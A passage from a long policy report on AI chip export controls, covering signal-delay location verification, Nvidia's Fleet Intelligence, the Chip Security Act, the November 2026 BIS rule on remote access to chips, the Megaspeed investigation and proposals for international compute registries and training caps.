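2. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to that chip and sends back the result.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from the right chip and not from another computer closer to the landmark.

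Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 1 millisecond, the signal spent at most half of that covering the distance between landmark and chip:

0.5 × 300 = 150 km

Light is slower in optical fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond, so for a signal that travels only through fibre the limit is

0.5 × 200 = 100 km

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out both limits. The fibre limit is tighter, but a radio or satellite link could beat it, whereas no signal can beat the 150 km limit. The time the chip spends signing the number counts as travel time, so each extra millisecond adds 100 to 150 km to the limit.

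A fast reply proves that a chip is near, because the chip can't answer before the challenge arrives. A slow reply proves almost nothing, because the chip's owner or a congested network could have delayed it. If a chip next door to a landmark in Shanghai takes 30 milliseconds to answer, the fibre limit shows only that it is within 3,000 km. A verifier therefore can't use a slow reply to a Chinese landmark to show that a chip is outside China. The landmark has to be near the chip's claimed location, and the chip has to answer fast enough to rule China out.

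How fast depends on geography. IAPS gives the first two distances in this table.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance (km) | Round trip must be under, at the speed of light (ms) | Round trip must be under, in fibre (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | about 600 | 4 | 6 |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | about 1,950 | 13 | 19.5 |

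A chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply to a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, in 3 milliseconds over a direct fibre. Detours and signing could add up to 10 milliseconds before the reply could also have come from Hainan. Malaysia, which appears often in accounts of smuggling, is therefore one of the easier countries to check. A data centre in Gdańsk would be harder to check because the landmark would have to be very close by.

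### Combining several landmarks

One landmark places the chip within a circle, and a second narrows its location to the area where the two circles overlap. If two landmarks are 250 km apart and each gets a reply in 1.5 milliseconds, the fibre limit puts the chip within 150 km of both. Each circle covers about 70,700 square kilometres, but the overlap covers about 5,600, or 8% of one circle. A third landmark in a different direction would usually shrink the overlap further.

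Some schemes use the delay to estimate the actual distance instead of a maximum. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a verifier could triangulate a chip's position this way, and notes that high accuracy would be especially useful near the border of a restricted country. But an estimate is easier to distort. If congestion or the owner slows replies to one landmark more than replies to another, the estimated position moves. With maximum distances, extra delay only enlarges the area that must contain the chip.

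### Accuracy on a real network

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled about 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. After experimenting with real response times, IAPS concluded that chips located where their owners say they are would often fail a test based on the speed of light, perhaps more than half the time.

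Repeating the test helps with congestion, because the verifier can keep only the fastest reply, but it doesn't help with a permanent detour. To account for a detour, the verifier needs more landmarks or has to adjust the limit to the delays measured between landmarks. An adjusted limit fits ordinary traffic better, but a private line with fewer detours might be faster than the limit assumes.

IAPS expects location errors of 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the landmarks. It cites one algorithm with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful. Half of that algorithm's errors were larger than the median, so even its estimates would be doubtful evidence of which country a chip near a border is in.

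Researchers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' software in Google's data centres. Transformer does not report how accurately the demonstration located the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls it a rudimentary version of the method. The demonstration is good evidence that a chip already on the market can sign a challenge and answer in time, but much weaker evidence that the method would work across thousands of data centres, some with owners who do not want to be found.

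The signature also has to come from the right chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it to make another machine respond in its place. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method was up to 100% accurate, but only in small-scale tests, where there are few chips to confuse with one another.

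A chip in a crate can't respond to a location check, so the check misses the journey and any time in a warehouse. Smugglers often act at this stage, re-exporting chips through a company in a third country. The verifier can notice a missing response later, but only with a register of the chips that should have responded by a certain date. A missing response can also have an innocent cause, since some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons.

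### Inspectors, satellites and returned chips

Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but the signals often fail to reach chips inside a data centre. IAPS also cites researchers who faked the signals with equipment costing about $200.

Avellar and Grunewald compare the main methods that could be in use within about a year. Their ratings, shown below, are based more on judgement than on trials.

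| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | People can forge them |
| Visit by an inspector | High | Costly, and the owner may stage what the inspector sees |
| Live video | Medium | Staging, or video generated by AI |
| Request to return a chip | High | Needs secure storage and trained staff at US diplomatic posts |
| Delay check | High | Works only on chips that are installed and connected |

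An auditor who visits a site can find things that a delay check can't, such as empty racks. To guard against staging like that alleged in the Supermicro case, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a switched-on chip could sign a message to confirm its identity. If the inspection is by video, the auditor can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular server or hold up a code.

For the return method, officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If 10% of an owner's chips are missing, 30 requests have a 96% chance of including at least one of them:

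1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the disruption would be small because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. Staff at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 A100s and H100s a year, or roughly five chips.

They recommend running delay checks continuously and following up suspicious results with a video call or a visit. This seems sensible given how few inspectors BIS has, though every stage depends on knowing which chips exist. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq had a related problem in the 1980s, when they concentrated on known facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

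### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia revealed in 2025 that it was building software that could locate its chips. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, the software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and a company official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That is a modest claim, since those services don't usually face owners who want to mislead them.

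The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install a small program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power use, errors and workload to a service that NVIDIA runs. Most customers would want it to find faults and idle machines. The program can't change the server's settings, and it is open source, so outsiders can examine its code.

Fleet Intelligence can also check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, a process called attestation. Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software offers only monitoring for the H100 and H200, which feature in several of the smuggling prosecutions. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that support later extended to the older A100.

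Customers can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature would make the report hard to alter afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is accurate. The site name, for instance, comes from the customer's installation, according to Nvidia's instructions. A fault, since corrected, also produced duplicate serial numbers for some GB200 chips, according to the release notes. An auditor who found the duplicates might easily have suspected fraud.

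On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to meet three House committees in private, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. They will have to provide location data for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed penalties for customers that refuse. Nvidia has not given a timetable or explained exactly how audits will verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

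The software covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, equal to about 3% of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped by late 2025. The new requirement should raise that number considerably, but it will still reveal little about a shell company that poses as an ordinary business and never installs the servers it buys.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching one in the House. That July the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

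The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location check for advanced AI chips sold abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that someone may have diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Commerce would then study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

The bill does not name a technology, and its requirement for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" (quoted by Avellar and Grunewald) would allow delay checks. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says companies could use periodic site audits instead, so a data centre without an internet connection could still comply. It adds that companies would have to prove where the chips are, so the government would not track them itself.

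By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported on 4 December that the agreed final package also included the act, with few changes, but Congress had not yet published the text or voted on it. She describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text allows inventory monitoring on its own, an exporter might comply by keeping good stock records, without a delay check.

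### The dispute over remote disabling

In Transformer's view, the American tracking bill helped to prompt the Chinese regulator's questions to Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025. In August Nvidia responded to the broader debate, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a back door is a hidden way into it. Nvidia argued that hackers could find and use either one.

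A remote off switch would be dangerous because anyone who gained control of it could stop many data centres at once. But a delay check doesn't need one. The chip signs a number and sends it back, and people decide what to do about the result. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could not use its software to switch off smuggled chips, even if the software helped find them in China.

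Foreign buyers still have some reason to worry, because IAPS suggests that regulators could eventually combine location checks with "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location they could not verify. The Chip Security Act's study of further safeguards could also revive the idea. IAPS's own experiments are a good argument against automatic locking. If chips that are where they should be fail a strict test half the time, a lock would shut down paying customers' chips, whereas an ordinary alarm would only lead to a phone call.

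AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that critics also compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal for a government back door in encrypted devices. The comparison is poor for a check that only measures signal delay, which reveals a chip's identity and rough location but none of the customer's data. It fits slightly better for Fleet Intelligence, which also sends Nvidia information about how busy the chips are. A cloud company might reasonably not want to share that with Nvidia, which also supplies its competitors.

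### Distrust, cost and old chips

In July 2025, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association urged Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking rules and to review their feasibility first. They wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because proving that would require using the technology widely first. It also notes that Nvidia had called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". Although a voluntary product can fail in ways that a legal requirement can't, Nvidia's decision to require its own version abroad makes the feasibility objection harder to sustain.

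The industry also fears that buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei. For now Huawei can't supply nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's, so this is more of a long-term risk. IAPS replies that location checks might help foreign buyers, because the United States would have less need for broad restrictions on whole countries. Malaysia would benefit from accepting the checks, but only if Washington relaxed the restrictions in return.

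Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure equals the price of about 500 H100s at $25,000 each. These estimates come from IAPS, which also produced much of the published case for the method, and they exclude the cost of investigating alarms. IAPS's estimates have risen since 2024, when it expected a simple system to cost under $1 million over several years.

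Time could be a bigger problem. The 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to act. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But supporters say the necessary keys are already in Nvidia's chips, and IAPS thinks a software update could take as little as six months, which would barely meet the deadline if nothing went wrong.

An update can reach chips that customers already own, but only if the owners install it, and the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason not to. A smuggled chip that didn't report its location wouldn't stand out, because many honest owners of older chips would have no duty to report. Most chips already smuggled would therefore stay hidden, and would matter less only as they became obsolete.

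Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia and use them remotely, and the check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia.

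## Limits on rented compute, November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy H100s could usually rent them in another country. On 19 November, a BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, brought large rentals of this kind under export control.

### Why renting was usually lawful

If a Malaysian company imported AI chips for its own data centre and rented them to a developer in Beijing, the chips went to a permitted owner and only the results of the calculations went to China. This arrangement was consistent with BIS's advice on cloud services. Companies could also read "for an entity" in the October 2023 rule as covering only chips that a Chinese company would own or receive.

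Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly on this basis. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

BIS took a stricter line in 2026. It confirmed in guidance that chips for a company headquartered in China needed a licence anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) reports that BIS also told genuine data centre operators they could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice.

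In its introduction to the November rule, BIS also claimed that "for an entity" had always covered some rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes two examples. In one, a Chinese company is the real purchaser of the chips, directly or indirectly. In the other, it remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

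A Chinese customer using a tenth of a Malaysian data centre would fit neither example, so National Law Review is too sweeping when it mocks BIS's new account as declaring that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. But an operator with one dominant Chinese customer may have followed BIS's published advice and, on the new account, still have broken the law for three years.

### How much compute was involved

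The figure of about 1 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 excludes rented compute because it is a count by owner. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). The New York Times reported that A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027, will hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and serve a large Chinese technology company (summarised in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*).

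If the servers cost $300 million, and each H100 costs $35,000 including its share of the server, A201 would have about 8,600 chips. Together they would provide about 136 million TPP, or 11 times the threshold in the new rule. Newer chips would probably give more compute for the money.

To estimate how many chips Chinese customers rent abroad, an analyst needs to know how many chips foreign data centres have and what share those customers rent. Power capacity and sales records give a rough count of the chips, but estimating the share requires details of private contracts. Malaysia's planned capacity for 2027 could power about 1.2 million H100s. As hypothetical examples, Chinese customers would have the use of 240,000 chips if they rented 20% of that capacity, and 600,000 if they rented 50%. Either amount would be large compared with the 1 million that Chinese companies had officially bought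 by the end of 2025.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that operates data centres in Southeast Asia, has faced allegations that go beyond renting compute. The Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation in November 2026, and Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out that timeline. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

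In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Commerce and Justice departments announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not identify the chips involved or explain why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

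Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation from October 2025. The investigation traced Megaspeed to a Singapore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, set up in 2023. Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips and allegedly either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China.

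Renting out the chips from a data centre in Malaysia may well have been lawful at the time, but sending them to China without a licence would not have been. Physical evidence could help show which happened. If the $2 billion bought H100s with their servers, it paid for about 57,000 chips, which would need about 84 megawatts at CoreWeave's 1,470 watts per chip. If Megaspeed only rented them out, equipment on that scale should still be running at its sites.

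Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export controls, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. When the allegations appeared in 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, Shilov reports.

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will refuse by default. The official reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that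 his country would continue its own investigation, according to HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*.

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted it for months, "but Commerce has the pen". President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a confrontation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. This is plausible, since Reuters reported in June that the government was holding back more than 100 other listings for the same reason. Bessent also blamed Nvidia, and asked whether it had seriously tried to find out who its customers were.

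Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the approvals for China, doubted that the listing would achieve much because BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends an Entity List entry to more foreign-made goods. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for chips such as the H100, but the omission matters more for weaker chips that the separate rule does not cover.

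Nvidia's no-sell list took effect much sooner than the government's, but companies further down the supply chain could not check it. A reseller that searched only the official lists between June 2025 and November 2026 would not have found Megaspeed.

### What the new rule counts

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced AI chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. Whether a company is restricted depends on the headquarters test, which covers 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule applies only to foreign data centres, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

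The limit of about 760 H100s equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, not enough to fill five 72-chip racks. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the limit. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. However, that exemption applied to the chips a buyer imported in a year, while the new threshold applies to the capacity a data centre makes available.

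Because it is a limit on capacity, it takes no account of how long a customer rents the chips.

| Rental | TPP | Chip-hours | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for one week | 15.8 million | 168,000 | Yes |
| 700 H100s for one year | 11.1 million | 6.1 million | No |

The second customer does 36 times as much computing. At 40% of peak speed, its chips would perform about 8.7 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The rule is therefore better at preventing fast training of a large model than at limiting the total compute a customer can use over a long period.

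Indirect access also counts. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model on them for a Chinese bank, the data centre is providing that compute "for" the bank. BIS's explanation, quoted by Holland & Knight, also mentions customers that provide models to a restricted company. A broad reading might include selling a Chinese business access to a hosted model. The TPP would then seem very hard to calculate, since thousands of customers may share the same chips.

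BIS excluded compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users. A social media company could rent any amount of compute abroad to choose which videos to show, provided the chip supplier files a report with BIS. The exclusion does not apply to systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

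The same chips can do both kinds of work. If the company also trained a chatbot on its recommender cluster at night, it would lose the exclusion, but its electricity bill would look much the same. A cloud provider probably could not tell the difference from its invoices either, so BIS will depend heavily on what the customer declares.

BIS will judge licence applications case by case, whereas it normally presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants its own data centre abroad. Renting may therefore remain the easier way to get compute outside China, even above the threshold.

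### Two sites with 500 chips each

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 500 H100s at each of two data centres in Poland. Each site provides

500 × 15,800 = 7.9 million TPP

and the two together provide 15.8 million. Whether the supplier needs a licence under the new threshold depends on whether the sites are "linked". The older requirement for a data centre's main user applies as well, and it depends on the customer's share of each site.

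| Sites | Compute counted together | Customer's share of each site | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked sites, 5,000 H100s each | 15.8 million TPP | 10% | Yes, above 12 million TPP |
| Two unlinked sites, 5,000 H100s each | 7.9 million TPP | 10% | No |
| Two unlinked sites, 800 H100s each | 7.9 million TPP | 62.5% | Yes, the customer uses more than half |

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. They don't need a dedicated cable between them. If a cloud company's software sends a Shanghai customer's jobs to whichever of its Polish sites has idle chips, those sites are almost certainly linked.

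The answer is less clear if two unrelated companies own the sites and the customer's software divides a training job between them. The sites then share a workload, although neither operator arranged it. A hardware supplier to either company would know of only 500 chips unless it asked about the customer's other rentals. Heavy, regular traffic between the sites would suggest a shared job, but the supplier cannot normally see it.

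Like the performance limits of 2022 and 2023, the threshold does not cap a customer's total number of chips. In the second row of the table, the customer has 1,000 H100s without a licence, and a third unlinked site would give it 1,500.

It is also unclear whether rentals to different customers count toward the same limit. Suppose one site rents 500 H100s to the Shanghai company and 300 to an unrelated company in Beijing, or 12.64 million TPP in all. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests adding the two rentals together. Katten writes of compute provided to "a" restricted company, which could mean that each customer has its own limit. A cautious operator would count both rentals toward one limit until BIS clarifies the rule.

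### Finding the final user

As part of its KYC checks, a supplier must find out from a data centre whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. There is no minimum shareholding, so the data centre has to look into a customer with a small Chinese investor, even though that investor alone would not make the customer restricted.

Law firms disagree about what follows if the data centre refuses to answer. A&O Shearman treats the refusal only as a red flag, but Holland & Knight says BIS will presume that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. Under either reading, a careful supplier would withhold the chips until it had an answer or a licence.

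A data centre's operator may not know whose work the servers are doing, especially in a colocation facility. The operator knows its tenant, the floor space and the electricity bill, and can tell from the meter that the servers are busy. But the tenant may be a cloud company that rents its chips to a reseller, whose customer may be training a model for yet another company. Each company in this chain has contracts only with the companies directly above and below it.

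WilmerHale says the rule applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware. In colocation this will often be the tenant, so a supplier that questions only the landlord may be asking the wrong company. In *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to ask for more information about their customers' customers, but warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. An operator may have to renegotiate a contract with years left to run.

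Earlier know-your-customer proposals would have made cloud firms report large users to the government. The November rule mostly requires suppliers to collect and keep that information themselves. BIS can examine it during an investigation but does not receive a regular list of who rents what.

### Chips already installed

An operator may also need a licence after the chips have arrived. If a Polish operator imports 5,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to the Shanghai company, BIS counts the new use as a transfer within Poland, which requires a licence even though the chips haven't moved. The original exporter is required to warn the buyer about this in advance, according to National Law Review (2026).

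Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS did not define the phrase, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. The rule took effect immediately, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old conditions.

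Operators need a licence by the 90-day deadline, but BIS controls how long approval takes. The Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what will happen to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the deadline passes. Stopping the service could breach a contract with a customer that has done nothing wrong.

### The five countries and the Emirates

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It will decide each application partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. BIS can add countries to the list.

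Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. Each report gives the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction. Officials could use these reports to add up the compute that Microsoft or Google has imported into Malaysia. National Law Review's list of the required items does not include serial numbers or the names of cloud customers, so the reports would not show whether a particular chip was still in Malaysia or who was renting it.

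The exemption covers only the import of chips. An American cloud company can bring 10,000 H100s into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence even to import the chips. This gives American cloud firms an advantage in the region, which local companies have some reason to resent.

In July 2026, BIS introduced an arrangement that gives the United Arab Emirates better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. According to The Legal 500, no licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on a list of approved companies. The limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to data centres in the Emirates.

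BIS also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, removing its country quotas, its exemption for small orders and its control on exporting model weights. Poland and India no longer face even a theoretical cap on the chips they can import. Shipments to about 45 countries now need a licence regardless of the buyer. Elsewhere, whether a shipment needs one depends mainly on who owns or uses the chips.

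### Legal doubts and the response

BIS may not have the power to enforce all of this. It earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

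BIS has a stronger case for new shipments, since it has long set conditions on what buyers may do with exported goods. Its case is weaker for chips that an operator has owned for years and rents to a new customer. WilmerHale also observes that BIS has not specified which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS warned operators of "future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a cloud company waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it needs.

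BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, even though it appeared under the name of Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. According to UA.News, Christopher Padilla, a former trade official, called BIS's attempt to distance itself from the rule unprecedented and saw a possible breakdown in coordination between agencies. This has added to the uncertainty for companies applying for licences, which have reason to wonder how consistently BIS will apply a policy that others wrote.

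Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA. Four days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia announced its plan to make data centres disclose their chips and electricity use.

A cloud partner could stay within Nvidia's reported limit on its Chinese business and still be well over the government's, because Nvidia's limit is a share that grows with the partner, while the government's is a fixed amount of TPP. If Chinese customers could use just under half of a data centre with 5,000 H100s, they would have nearly 2,500 chips, more than three times the federal threshold. At a site with 50,000, the threshold would allow them only about 1.5% of the chips without a licence.

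Egan and Heim preferred supervised renting to a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. The November rule allows this because BIS can approve large rentals and attach conditions. If BIS refuses almost every application, the rule will in practice be close to the ban that Egan and Heim opposed, at least for customers who need more than 760 H100s in one place.

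## Proposals to count and cap every large holder, 2023 to 2026

The November rule limits what Chinese companies may rent abroad, but an American company can still buy as many AI chips for domestic use as it can afford and power. Since 2023 researchers have proposed agreements that would bind every large holder of compute, including those in the countries that write the rules. Most of these researchers want to slow or stop the training of the most powerful models because they think such models could cause a catastrophe no matter who builds them. Neither China nor the United States has reason to accept a cap that the other's companies can ignore, so each would have to be able to check the other's chips.

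### How a registry would work

Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry of AI chips as one option among several, and they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity. Sastry and colleagues suggest a fingerprint based on the chip's own physical properties, but nobody has settled how to do this cheaply without harming the chip.
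2. Producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a shared ledger.
3. Auditors compare the ledger with the chips that owners actually hold. They can visit, ask for serial numbers at random, or use signal-delay checks.
4. If a chip is missing, the ledger shows who had it last, and that company is liable.

Auditors could then draw up a balance for each country, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium. Suppose a country starts with 500,000 chips, receives 200,000, exports 30,000 and scraps 5,000 (all invented figures). It should have

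500,000 + 200,000 − 30,000 − 5,000 = 665,000

If the auditors find 658,000, about 1% are missing.

Scrapped chips are a weak point in this sum. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the owners of 10 million chips would replace 45,000 annually. If nobody checked that those chips were broken, owners could falsely report 100,000 working chips as scrapped in a little over two years.

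Chips sold before the registry began are a bigger problem, because the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some proposals leave these older chips out because new ones will eventually outnumber them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declarations, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They would require owners to declare their chips, then check the declarations using sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and surprise inspections.

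### From a list to a cap

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation. MIRI expects artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them at a monitored site, and countries would have 120 days to move them there.

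Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000. Together they have about 250,000 TPP, roughly a fiftieth of the threshold in the November rule, so the treaty would affect many universities and ordinary companies. At 40% of peak speed, they would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, so a small owner could easily do a run that required approval without requesting it.

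The ban on larger runs is strict too. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both were available to download in 2025, but the treaty would prohibit training new models on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think the consequences of setting it too high would be enormous.

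Gathering the chips together would let inspectors see how owners use them. Owners could still run existing models, but inspectors would need to make sure that they were not secretly training new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a site with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure electricity and network traffic from outside the chips. Inspectors could also repeat some of an owner's declared work to see whether they got the same result. If they still had doubts, they could order the chips off and check that they stayed off. With all the chips in one building, an operator could cut the power from a single point.

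*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes that governments guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups. Officials would license sales, record where each advanced chip is and inspect data centres. The plan has no FLOP limit. To stop the United States or China from racing to superintelligence, it relies on the threat of sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and, at the extreme, escalating to strikes on data centres. This requires no treaty, but each country must know where its rival's chips are to threaten the data centres that hold them.

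Several other designs fall between a registry and the MIRI treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines a registry with limits on chip production and training. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) calls for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI hardware would report its use directly to the agency, which could lower the limit on compute as algorithms improved.

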